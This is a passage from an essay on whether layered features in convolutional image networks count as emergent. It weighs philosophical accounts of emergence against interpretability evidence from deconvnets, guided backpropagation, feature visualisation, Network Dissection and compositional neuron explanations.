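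Bedau meant weak emergence to be a feature of the world, according to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, but some critics object that a definition based on what one can derive only describes what someone knows. The objection is weaker if a computation has no shorter equivalent, because that would be a mathematical fact about the computation, regardless of what anyone knows.

### When the parts themselves change

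So far the parts have stayed the same when they entered the whole, but in Humphreys's own account of ontological emergence they change. *Transformational Emergence* gives the example of a mob, in which normally rational people gather, influence one another, and become irrational and violent. The mob's behaviour is plausibly reducible to the psychology its members have now, though perhaps not to the psychology they arrived with.

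In *Emergence*, a review of Humphreys's book, Yates (2018) explains that transformational emergence, in which a system's fundamental parts change their essential nature, is meant to oppose a view Humphreys calls generative atomism. Generative atomism holds that the parts never change in this way, and that a system's properties follow entirely from the properties of its parts and the laws that govern those parts in isolation.

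This doesn't happen in the car unit. When a window is at the top, W_top is 1 whether or not there is a wheel below it, and whether or not the car unit exists, because the computation runs in only one direction. Humphreys's earlier theory of fusion doesn't fit either. In fusion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, two properties merge into a new one and cease to exist separately. The detectors' activations don't disappear when the car unit uses them, and other units can use them too.

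This defends Humphreys's premise better than anything in the post on networks. If ontological emergence requires the parts to change, composition from unchanged parts rules it out, however much the arrangement matters.

Yates raises two difficulties for the theory behind this defence. Humphreys doubts that the mob is a case of real ontological emergence, because neuroscience could probably explain how its members change. Real emergence therefore requires a transformation that nothing more basic explains. Yet Humphreys says his theory has the advantage of requiring no "natural piety", the philosopher Samuel Alexander's phrase for accepting a fact without explanation. Yates objects that an unexplained transformation requires as much piety as an unexplained property.

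Yates's other difficulty, about magnets, is more damaging here. Below a critical temperature, the magnetic dipoles in a piece of iron line up and the iron stays magnetised. This magnetism seems novel, autonomous and a property of the whole, yet it apparently results from local interactions between dipoles whose nature never changes. Yates can't tell whether Humphreys would call it ontologically emergent. He quotes an early remark in the book that such emergence can occur in systems with the central features of generative atomism. If Humphreys meant that, then even on his own theory emergence can occur without the parts changing.

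### One image and a whole training run

All these conclusions concern the forward pass, in which a network with fixed weights processes one image from the first layer to the last. Training also takes place in time, over many passes with changes to the weights in between, but the question there is whether the trained unit is emergent relative to the initial weights, the photographs and the training rule, not whether one layer is emergent relative to another.

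During training the parts do change, and they change partly because of the whole they belong to. Let v be one of the weights inside the window detector, let E be the error of the network's scores, and suppose that the detector gives graded values, as real units do. The training program changes v by

−η × (∂E/∂C) × (∂C/∂W_top) × (∂W_top/∂v)

plus a similar term for every other route from v to the error. Here η is a small step size, and each fraction is a slope, which measures how fast the upper quantity changes when the lower one does. The slope ∂C/∂W_top is 1 when the car unit is active and 0 when rectification has set it to zero. The car unit therefore influences how the window detector develops, although in the forward pass it has no effect on the detector at all.

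This resembles the mob quite closely. The parts change through their interactions and end up with properties that determine the behaviour of the whole. By Humphreys's strict standard it is still not ontological emergence, because the training rule explains every change. It isn't emergence in Broad's sense either, since his archangel could deduce the final weights from the initial weights, the rule, and the photographs in the order they were used.

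Training is a better candidate for weak emergence than the forward pass. Each change to the weights depends on the changes before it, over many thousands of steps, and people usually find out what a network will learn by training it. López-Rubio's claim that nobody could have inferred in advance that bed and tree detectors would exist is about this process.

Humphreys's argument applies only to the forward pass, not to training. One can derive each layer of an untrained network from the layer below, just as in a trained one, but the untrained network has no car unit. Being able to derive one layer from another therefore can't explain how the car unit came to exist. Even if training were emergent in some strong sense, the finished unit could still compute the simple formula for C.

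### Whether composed things can be emergent

The best argument against Humphreys's premise is that emergence was always supposed to be a property of composed things. Broad's definition begins with a whole that consists of A, B and C. His most plausible example of emergence was chemical compounds, even though he accepted that the silver and chlorine in silver chloride completely determine its properties.

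More recent philosophers also include composition in their definitions of emergence. In *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Jessica Wilson (2024) defines metaphysical emergence as a combination of dependence and autonomy. An emergent thing depends materially on a configuration of smaller things that exists at the same time, but it is distinct from that configuration and has effects of its own. Showing that a car feature consists of window and wheel features confirms the expected dependence but doesn't show whether the car feature is autonomous. Her definition doesn't fit layers perfectly, because a network computes its lower layers first rather than all layers at the same time. Layers partly resemble both of the kinds of emergence that Wilson (2024) separates in a footnote in *Replies*: emergence between levels at one time, and the kind in theories like Humphreys's, which involves interactions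 at a single level.

The car unit's multiple realizability is a weak reason to doubt that it reduces to its inputs and weights. Philosophers call a higher-level state multiply realizable when many different arrangements of the base produce it. Here, a later layer whose only input is C behaves identically for 15 of the 16 combinations of detector values, which a critic could call a kind of autonomy. Wilson notes that discussions of emergence often treat multiple realizability as a reason to doubt reduction, but Wimsatt argues that it follows from the mere existence of levels of composition and is no obstacle to reduction. Even if later layers respond identically to different detector values, C need not have any effect that one couldn't derive from its inputs and the weights.

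Humphreys could reply that this compatibility is too easy to establish. If dependence on arrangement is sufficient for emergence, then clocks are emergent, as are the stability of a pile of rocks and almost everything else except mass. He presumably had something more remarkable in mind when he listed the reasons why layers look emergent. He could accept that networks contain a great deal of emergence in Wimsatt's sense and still maintain that composition removes the appearance of anything beyond that.

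This position is reasonable, but it leaves out conceptual emergence, the kind he used networks to illustrate. People can understand the car unit without new concepts only because windows and wheels are already familiar, and composition alone doesn't guarantee familiar parts.

A more radical response is to give up the concept. The philosopher John Heil, in *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science*, argues that talk of emergence hides ignorance by treating gaps in explanation as gaps in reality. He says that philosophers disagree about what causation is but agree on plenty of examples, whereas rival accounts of emergence seem to describe entirely different phenomena.

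The car unit supports Heil on this point. It is emergent under only one of Broad's and Wimsatt's definitions, even though both are compatible with the same account of its outputs and how it computes them. Calling it emergent explains none of those outputs. Broad's chemical example also fits Heil's diagnosis. Within a few years of Broad's book, quantum mechanics began to explain chemical bonds and so to close a gap he had thought might be permanent.

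The criticism works less well against Wimsatt, who will call a property emergent even after its mechanism has been explained, and who thinks knowing which of his conditions fail is more informative than knowing that the property is emergent. One could drop the word and keep the conditions. They describe tests a researcher can run on an image or a network, such as swapping the window and the wheel, or removing one of them, and checking whether the car unit still responds.

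## Evidence from pictures of what units respond to

Humphreys relied on pictures when he claimed that one layer represents edges and the next represents combinations of edges. Such pictures are easy to make for the first layer. Its weights multiply pixel values directly, so displaying a filter's weights as shades of grey or colour shows the pattern it matches. A second-layer filter's weights multiply activations instead, and displaying them as an image shows nothing recognisable. To get pictures for units after the first layer, researchers trace an activation back to the pixels, build an image that activates the unit, or collect the photographs that activate it most.

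### Tracing an activation back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a classifier with five convolutional layers on ImageNet and attached a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, to each of them. A deconvnet applies the classifier's own filters in reverse and learns nothing itself. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run a photograph through the classifier and record where the largest number in each pooling block was. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches.
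2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch gives, with zeros in the rest of the block.
4. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
5. Filter with the transposed weights: send each value back along the connections that fed it, multiplied by the same weights, and add up whatever arrives at each position.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until the values reach the pixels.

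Suppose that the edge detector whose rows are −1, 0, 1 had its largest activation in a pooling block at the top right, with a value of 2. Unpooling puts the 2 back in that position and zeros in the other three, and rectification changes nothing. Filtering then adds twice the filter's weights to the pixels in the window that produced the activation, so each row receives −2, 0 and 2. The result is darker on the left and lighter on the right, a small picture of the edge that activated the unit. For a late unit, the deconvnet adds up many such patterns, and their sum resembles a fragment of the original photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out.

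For layers 2 to 5, Zeiler and Fergus randomly selected units and traced each unit's nine strongest activations across ImageNet's validation photographs. For layer 1, they could look at the filters directly.

| Layer | What the pictures showed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Edges and blobs of colour |
| 2 | Corners and other combinations of edges and colours |
| 3 | Textures such as mesh patterns, and text |
| 4 | Patterns more specific to certain categories, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs |
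| 5 | Whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

The traced pictures sometimes reveal something that is hard to see in the photographs. The nine image patches for one layer-5 unit seemed to have little in common, but the traced pictures all showed grass in the background. The pictures also showed that many first-layer filters in the network that won the 2012 competition matched either very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between. Zeiler and Fergus therefore made the filters smaller and moved them in shorter steps, and accuracy improved.

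The sequence loosely fits the textbook account. Layer 3 includes units that respond to textures, where the account predicts shapes or parts, and the grass unit in layer 5 does not respond to the foreground object or any part of it. Any network whose receptive fields grow from layer to layer would also show some progression from small patterns to large ones.

### Building an image that excites a unit

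Feature visualisation by optimisation needs no photograph. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in the survey *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, trace the basic algorithm to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009. It starts with an image x of random pixel values and computes the slope of the unit's activation a with respect to every pixel. It then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation:

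x ← x + η × (∂a/∂x)

Here η is again a small step size. The program repeats this update until a stable pattern appears. Feature visualisation uses the same mathematics as training, but it changes the image instead of the weights.

For units in deep layers, the plain method tends to give unnatural images that nobody can interpret. Researchers therefore regularise it by maximising a(x) − λ(x), where λ(x) is a penalty for images they consider implausible. One common penalty stops a few extreme pixel values from dominating the image, and another blurs the image to reduce very fine detail. These penalties are also a weakness, because people choose them partly for how good the results look, so a pleasing picture may reflect the penalty as much as the unit.

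Collecting the photographs that activate a unit most avoids this problem, but it can't always separate features that occur together in the world. A wheel detector and a car detector, for example, may well select the same pictures of cars. Optimisation can separate such features. An ordinary car equally excites the car unit C from the previous section and the similar unit that ignores arrangement, but the second unit is most active when there are windows and wheels at both positions. Successful optimisation would therefore produce a car with its parts in place for C and a jumble of windows and wheels for the other unit.

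### Whether the traced pictures are artefacts

The deconvnet takes its switches from a particular photograph, so the detail in its pictures may come from the photograph and not from anything the unit has learned. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) tested this on an ImageNet classifier without pooling, which has no switches, so the deconvnet can run without a photograph. This gave clear patterns for the first three layers, although the familiar edge-like filters appeared only in the third layer, not the first. For higher layers, the deconvnet produced no sharp or recognisable structure. The paper's explanation is that a higher unit responds to many different patterns, so no single image can represent them all, and the method needs a photograph to select one.

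Springenberg and colleagues then proposed guided backpropagation, which gives sharp pictures of higher units even without switches. It differs from the deconvnet in how it passes values back through rectification. Let y be the value that entered the rectification when the network processed the photograph, and R the value coming back from the layer above.

| Method | Passes R back only if |
|---|---|
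| Ordinary gradient (saliency map) | y > 0 |
| Deconvnet | R > 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | y > 0 and R > 0 |

Guided backpropagation still uses information from the photograph, because y depends on it. The pattern of active and inactive units replaces the switches.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed how much of the sharpness comes from the photograph. They analysed a small, untrained network with one convolutional layer and random weights. They proved that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation from any category score approximately reproduces the input photograph, while the ordinary gradient gives only noise.

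At any place in the image, about half of the random filters respond positively, and these slightly resemble the patch there. Guided backpropagation keeps only these filters and gives them only positive weights. When it adds them up, their resemblances to the patch accumulate and their random differences cancel out, so the sum looks like the patch, and the patches together look like the photograph. The ordinary gradient also uses negative weights, which cancel the resemblance. The deconvnet ignores whether a filter responded, so it also gives noise in this network. But with max-pooling, the switches mostly select filters that did respond, so the deconvnet behaves much like guided backpropagation.

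Nie and colleagues confirmed this with a photograph of a tabby cat. In a VGG network with random weights, both methods reproduced the cat in fine detail. In a trained VGG network, they reproduced only part of it, because trained filters don't respond to patches that lack certain patterns, such as edges. The pictures hardly depended on which category score the methods started from. When a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made the network classify it as a busby (a tall fur hat), the ordinary gradient changed a lot, but the pictures from both methods stayed almost the same.

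In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this comparison into a general test. They replaced the trained weights of an ImageNet classifier with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and checked whether the pictures changed. Pictures made with the ordinary gradient changed, but those made with guided backpropagation barely changed, even when all the weights were random. An edge detector, which uses no neural network, produced very similar pictures. They also analysed an untrained network with a single convolutional layer. Several methods drew edges there too, because the gradient at a pixel depends on which filter positions around it are active, and that pattern changes where the image changes. A picture full of edges is therefore poor evidence that a unit represents edges, unless one can check the unit's weights directly, as in the first layer.

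*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether guided backpropagation passes such tests depends on the task. When images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps looked clearly different from those for a random network. In a photograph with one large object, however, a correct map and a map of all the edges may be hard to tell apart.

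Humphreys's suspicion that the transparent representations might be artefacts was partly right. Much of the fine detail in a deconvnet picture comes from the photograph, while the trained filters affect which parts of the photograph remain. These criticisms apply less directly to Zeiler and Fergus's results than to maps of a whole classification. Nie and Adebayo and their colleagues mainly traced category scores, which draw on the entire image, whereas Zeiler and Fergus traced single activations with limited receptive fields. Zeiler and Fergus's main finding also doesn't depend on the deconvnet. If the nine patches that most activate a unit all show dogs' faces, readers can see this in the photographs themselves.

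### How optimised images can mislead

Optimised images can misrepresent a unit even though they can't copy detail from a photograph. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose optimised image shows a doughnut. The unit takes input from the network's existing feather and doughnut units, and from a small added classifier that distinguishes photographs from optimised images. For a photograph, the added classifier pushes the doughnut signal below zero, so rectification removes it. For an optimised image, it removes the feather signal in the same way. By repeating this circuit across the last layer of Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, they shuffled the optimised images among all the layer's units. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

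Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether the optimised image for a category activates the same units in an unaltered Inception-V1 as photographs of that category. They scaled similarity so that 1 matches the activations for two photographs of the same category, such as two cats, and 0 matches those for photographs of different categories, such as a cat and an aeroplane. The similarity between an optimised image and photographs of its category was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

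The mismatch extends to layers where other researchers had reported features for parts of objects, so the network may classify real cats through different intermediate units even if the optimised image for a cat unit contains eyes and ears. Differences in the earliest layers alone might be harmless, since an optimised cat could have odd colours and still have a cat's ears. The test covered only output units, and pictures of units in the middle of the network may be more faithful.

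Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit. Even someone who knows exactly which images give a unit's highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, can't guarantee a better prediction for other images than the midpoint between the two values without strong assumptions about the unit. This is because for any function that fits what they know, another has the same extremes but behaves very differently elsewhere. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that pictures are useless for typical trained units. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

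An untrained network can also serve as a control for pictures made by optimisation. In *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, Badger (2022) started from random pixels and changed them until the activations in one layer of a ResNet matched those for a photograph of a Dalmatian. In a trained network, early layers gave a nearly perfect copy of the photograph, and late layers gave a cartoon-like dog with different spots. In an untrained network, the images became less informative with depth, so the cartoon-like dog is at least partly a result of training. Badger also found that, in untrained networks, the generated image could become less like the photograph even as its activations became more like the photograph's. Each generated picture is only one of many images that can produce nearly the same activations.

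### Whether the pictures help people predict a unit's response

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pictures help people predict the activations of units throughout Inception-V1. Participants saw reference images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

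In an experiment with 10 participants, they chose correctly 82% of the time (± 4) after seeing optimised images and 92% (± 2) after seeing photographs. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any reference images, they did little better than chance. A second experiment, with 23 participants, included a harder condition with only one strongly activating reference image. Accuracy in that condition was 65% (± 5) for optimised images and 73% (± 4) for photographs. People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than lay people.

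Optimised images thus contain information about inner units, but a set of photographs contains more. The scores were high partly because the task was easy. Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best performance people could reach, so one of the two new photographs was always among those that activate the unit most and the other among those that activate it least. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether anyone could predict a moderate activation.

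Later work has found a flaw in this kind of test. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zimmermann and colleagues extended the test to nine networks and found accuracies of 83% for a ResNet and 80% for a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. Colin and colleagues repeated the test for these two networks, but replaced the strongly activating images with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for the ResNet (62 participants) and 53.6% for the transformer (46 participants). They could apparently rule out one photograph because it resembled the weakly activating images. Borowski and colleagues' condition with a single strongly activating image avoids this shortcut, but having fewer images also makes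 the task harder.

Colin and colleagues designed a different test, in which participants click on the part of a new photograph where they expect a feature to be active. They applied it to six vision transformers, testing features from sparse autoencoders rather than single units. Sparse autoencoders are second networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Participants saw an optimised image, nine photographs, and maps of where the feature was active in them. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the networks' median scores ranged from 71 to 86. A separate task asked people to describe features in words and rate their confidence. Confidence was highest for DINOv2, the network with the lowest score on the clicking task, so people's confidence that they understand a feature is an unreliable guide to how well they can predict where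 it will be active. The 377 participants whose answers counted in the two tasks saw features only from the end of each network, so the results don't show how the ease of understanding features changes from layer to layer.

Newer methods produce better-looking optimised images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a prediction task in which 174 participants saw images from a method called MACO, images from an older method, or no images. The condition significantly affected how often they chose correctly. However, this is a weak test for inner layers because the units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a familiar category. *VITAL* (2025) also covers inner units. It reports a study in which 58 people rated how well pictures matched a word or a unit's most activating photographs, and described other pictures in their own words. The new method did much better than its competitors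 on these tasks and also beat them in a choice test like the earlier ones. However, ratings of resemblance favour natural-looking pictures, and a picture can look natural without reflecting how the network processes photographs.

### The same picture from different parts

For many units, people can use these pictures to predict roughly which photographs will activate the unit. This supports a modest version of Humphreys's readability premise, but it gives little support to his composition premise, because networks can compute the same feature from different parts.

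Two networks could each have a unit that gives the total brightness of a 3 by 3 block of pixels, one computing it from three units that each add up a row and the other from three units that each add up a column. Pixel values are never negative, so rectification changes nothing, and the two brightness units give the same output as each other for any image. The optimised image is a white square for both, and the same photographs activate both most strongly.

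The deconvnet can't distinguish the two networks either, even though it uses their weights. If the block is completely white, the activation is 9. The deconvnet sends 9 back to each row unit, and each row unit sends 9 to each of its three pixels. With column units, every pixel also receives 9. The picture shows only the total that reaches each pixel, so it doesn't show whether that total came through row units or column units.

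Traced pictures can also hide whether a unit depends on arrangement. Suppose someone applies guided backpropagation to an image of an ordinary car, once for the car unit C and once for the unit that ignores arrangement. Both units send 1 back to the active window detector at the top and the active wheel detector at the bottom. C sends −1 to the other two detectors and the other unit sends them 1, but the method passes nothing through those detectors because they are inactive, so the two pictures are identical.

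These problems matter least for Humphreys's example of edges followed by combinations of edges. In a network without shortcut connections, second-layer units receive only first-layer features, which can be inspected directly, so a corner detector in the second layer almost certainly uses edges. The unit for dogs' faces in layer 4 is a harder case because its input comes from layer 3, where Zeiler and Fergus saw mainly textures. It might combine detectors for eyes and noses that their selection of units missed, or it might respond to furry texture around a few dark spots. Its picture could show a dog's face in either case.

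## Evidence from matching units to labelled parts

A unit for dogs' faces can combine detectors for eyes and noses only if the network contains such detectors. To find out how many part detectors a network has, researchers compare its units' responses to photographs with the object parts that people have outlined and named in them. If hardly any units match a part, Humphreys's composition premise is doubtful, at least for features represented by single units. If many do, researchers still have to show that the network computes its features for wholes from these part detectors.

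### Turning units into part detectors

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, examined AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They used a version further trained for object detection, which means finding each object in a photograph and drawing a box around it. Their labels came from PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs with outlined parts. They excluded very small and rare parts, leaving 105 parts from 16 kinds of object, such as a cat's ear and a bicycle's wheel. Nobody had trained the network on these labels, so "emerge" in the title refers to emergence through learning.

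Their procedure tests how well each unit detects each part:

1. Crop the photograph to the object and run it through the network.
2. Treat every local peak in the unit's grid of activations as a detection, and use the activation there as its score.
3. Start with the receptive field of that peak as a box, then move and resize the box with a regressor. This is a formula fitted separately for each pair of unit and part, and it uses the position of the peak and the activations in the 3 by 3 block around it.
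4. Count the detection as correct if the box and the annotated part have an overlap of at least 0.4.
5. Rank all detections by score and compute the average precision, which is 100 if the unit finds every instance of the part and ranks them all above any false detection.

Overlap here means intersection over union (IoU), the area both boxes cover divided by the area at least one of them covers. Two boxes of equal size have an IoU of 0.4 when they share about 57% of their area.

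One unit may respond only to wheels seen from the side and another only to wheels seen at an angle. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore also searched for the best combination of units for each part, pooling the detections of all its units. Their genetic algorithm started with 200 random combinations, then kept and recombined the better ones, with random changes, for 100 generations. The final combinations in layer 5, AlexNet's last convolutional layer, contained about 19 units on average.

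The test was designed to favour the network, and even used photographs from its training set. Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts had a combination of units in layer 5 that scored above 30, a threshold the paper calls generous. For 71 parts, a combination found more than half of the instances, but often with many false alarms. Many units therefore respond to a part but also to many other things.

Even 34 may be too many, because the regressor can account for much of a unit's score. The best first-layer unit scored 48.7 for a horse's torso, although its filter covers only 11 by 11 pixels and can't respond to a torso as such. Without the regressor, first-layer units scored zero for torsos. A high score for a part that fills much of the object's box is therefore weak evidence of a feature for that part. The evidence for wheels and heads is more convincing. The best single unit for a bicycle's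 wheel scored 14.2 in the first layer and 57.1 in the fifth, and the best one for a person's head went from 6.6 to 58.2.

Small parts mostly scored poorly. The best combinations in layer 5 scored only 7.0 for an aeroplane's engine and 2.6 for a person's foot, and the correlation between a part's size and its score was 0.7. But if the network builds heads from eyes, its eye detectors should be in a layer below its head detectors, and a count limited to layer 5 could miss them. The best units for a cat's eye were in layers 2 and 3, with scores slightly above 10, compared with 4.3 in layer 5. The textbook account predicts this order, though a score of 10 is poor. Cats' ears don't fit the pattern, since the best unit for them was in layer 5, as was the best unit for cats' heads.

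### Depth and training task

The average score of the best combinations over all 105 parts rose with each layer of AlexNet, from 9.6 in the first to 24.2 in the fifth. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues then compared networks with different training and depth. For VGG, the columns are for the last layer of its third, fourth and fifth blocks.

| Network and training | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
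| AlexNet, ImageNet then object detection | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet only | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| AlexNet, scenes | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| AlexNet, object detection only | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.2 |
| VGG, ImageNet then object detection | 12.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
| VGG, ImageNet only | 12.4 | 19.6 | 22.1 |

Units in networks trained to recognise objects matched labelled parts better than units in the network trained to recognise scenes, where scores also hardly rose from layer to layer. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues concluded that a network learns parts to the extent that its task requires them. A network can recognise a beach from water and sky, for example, without detecting wheels or legs. Scores were also low after training on object detection alone, probably because there were too few training photographs.

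The effect of having more layers is less clear. VGG matched parts better than AlexNet after training in object detection but not after training on ImageNet alone, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attributed its advantage to better performance at the task rather than to depth itself. In both networks, however, later layers matched parts better than earlier ones.

### What people see in the same units

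PASCAL-Part doesn't label everything, so a unit that responded to car door handles would match none of its labels. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore had two annotators look at all 256 units in layer 5, separately for each of the 16 kinds of object. For each combination of unit and object, an annotator saw the ten photographs with the strongest activation and judged whether the active regions showed the same thing in at least seven of them.

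For each kind of object, an average of 7% of the units (18) matched a part, 3% matched a background such as grass, and 10% matched something else, often a colour, a texture, a piece of a part or several parts together. Most of the rest matched nothing the annotators could identify. Because the 7% applies to one kind of object at a time, the share of units that match a part of at least one kind could be well above 7%. Some units must match parts of several kinds, since 18 units for each of 16 kinds makes 288 matches, more than the number of units in the layer.

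Annotators recognised 59 of the 105 labelled parts in at least one unit, as well as 29 parts that PASCAL-Part lacks, such as a bicycle's spokes and a bird's belly. This test is much easier to pass than the first because it uses only the ten strongest responses. Earlier impressions from visualisation also relied on strong responses, which may be why parts seemed so common.

The units that matter most for recognising an object match parts far more often. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues switched off one unit at a time and measured how much the score for the correct object fell. On average, only nine units per kind of object had a clear effect, and 40% of these matched a part. Another 30% matched something else, mostly pieces of parts or assemblies of parts, and 18% matched nothing identifiable. The average score started at 69.2 and fell by 48.6 points when the influential units were switched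 off together, compared with 28.8 points when all the others were.

These results favour the textbook account more than the 7% figure does. A network could build its representations of objects from a few part features while many other units contribute little. Assemblies of parts and pieces of parts may also belong in a part-whole hierarchy, since a wing joined to a tail is a larger part of a bird. But the experiment does not show how the influential units get their values.

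Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also blacked out labelled parts in the photographs. The more this lowered the score, the better the part's detector tended to be, with a correlation of 0.65. Size could explain some of this, because larger parts had better detectors and blacking them out lowered the score more.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the matching and extended it beyond parts. They merged several collections of labelled images into one, Broden, with labels for 584 objects, 234 parts, 468 scenes, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Their method uses no regressor and doesn't tell the network where the object is.

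For each unit k, they chose a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. They enlarged the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and kept the region above the threshold, M. They then compared M with L, the region that people had labelled with concept c, adding up areas over the whole collection:

IoU(k, c) = total area in both M and L / total area in M or L or both

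Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size exceed it when they share 8% of their area. One reason for setting it low is that M is so small. If a concept covers 5% of the same images, the score can't exceed 0.1 even when M lies entirely inside it. They report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so comparisons between networks are more informative than any single count.

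Human raters checked whether the automatic labels described the image regions that most activated each unit. Among units that people could interpret at all, the raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in AlexNet's first layer and 71% in its fifth. They accepted 82% and 91% of the labels written by people for those layers.

Bau and colleagues counted detectors in each layer of two AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on scenes. In both, detectors for colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth. This agrees with the textbook account, but the early layers' small receptive fields partly guarantee this result. Broden has no labels for edges, corners or curves, so the method can't test the early steps from edges to shapes.

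The network trained on scenes had more detectors for high-level concepts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found the reverse for parts of objects. The two results are compatible, because a bed is part of a bedroom much as a wheel is part of a car. Which features count as parts therefore depends on what the network has to recognise.

### Rotating the axes

Matching concepts to single units makes sense only if single units are special. Earlier work had found that random mixtures of units were as easy to interpret as the units themselves. To test this finding, Bau and colleagues rotated the axes of a layer, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all the units in that layer.

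Suppose a layer has only two units, W for wheels and F for fur. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

r₁ = (W + F) / √2
r₂ = (F − W) / √2

Now r₁ responds to both wheels and fur, so neither label fits it well. But the rotation loses no information, because (r₁ − r₂) / √2 equals W. If the next layer undoes the rotation before applying its own weights, the network gives the same outputs as before.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activations of the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, while accuracy stayed the same by construction. Partial rotations reduced the number of concepts by less.

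Labelled concepts therefore match single units much more often than they match random directions, so it is reasonable to look at single units first. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a later paper by the same group, draws the same conclusion. Rectification may partly explain this difference, since it acts on each unit separately and so treats the units' axes differently from all other directions. However, the experiment compared units only with random directions, and well-chosen directions might match concepts even better than units do.

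The same result shows that the number of matching units is a poor measure of part-whole composition. The rotated network computes every feature for a whole from the same information and in the same way as the original, yet it has 80% fewer matches. If another network has few units for parts, it may lack part features, or it may represent them along directions that don't align with any single unit. A high count doesn't establish composition either, because a network might have a wheel unit and not use it to recognise cars.

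### Logical formulas for units

Network Dissection gives each unit a single label, which is often too crude. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described units with logical formulas instead. They examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on scenes. The formula for one of these, unit 483, is

(water OR river) AND NOT blue

A pixel satisfies this formula if people labelled it as water or river and its colour isn't blue. Mu and Andreas compared the region formed by these pixels with the unit's active region, using the same overlap score as Bau and colleagues.

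There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search. At each step, the search adds one concept to each of the ten best formulas, using AND, OR and NOT, and keeps the ten best results. When they raised the maximum length from one concept to ten, the average score rose from 0.059 to 0.099. A rise was to be expected, since a higher limit only adds candidates. The final score is still low, and they acknowledge that much of the units' behaviour remains unexplained.

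The formulas can correct mistakes in single-concept labels. Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", but a formula with ten concepts showed that it responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. Another unit matched "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, a feature for which Broden has no label. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, while the other 31% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

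These formulas are compositional in the semantic sense because they combine concepts to describe a unit. They don't describe how the network combines lower units to compute that unit's response. The labels "water" and "blue" come from people who annotated images, and the network may have no unit for either. The formula for unit 483 would be the same whether the unit gets a positive input from a water detector and a negative one from a blue detector or simply responds to greyish ripples.

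Formulas of this kind can't express the arrangement of parts. The connectives apply to one pixel at a time, and no pixel belongs to both a window and a wheel, so "window AND wheel" describes an empty region. No formula in this language accurately describes the car unit C, which requires a window above a wheel. Mu and Andreas left relations such as "above" and "below" for future work.

Later researchers have improved the search and the labels. The original formulas describe only a unit's highest activations, so La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco divided the activations into several ranges and looked for a formula for each (*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, 2023). Beam search may miss the best formula because it drops partial formulas that score badly, even if they would lead to the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for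 Neurons* (2025) addresses this weakness.

The method also depends on images with outlined concepts and, as *CoSy* (2024) notes, mainly suits convolutional units. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces the human outlines with ones from another model and lets users add or remove concepts. This could have provided a label for vertical rails, but the second model's errors would affect the explanations. The formulas still combine concepts pixel by pixel with AND, OR and AND NOT, so none of these improvements brings them closer to describing how a unit gets its value from the layer below.

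### Whether a label can be right

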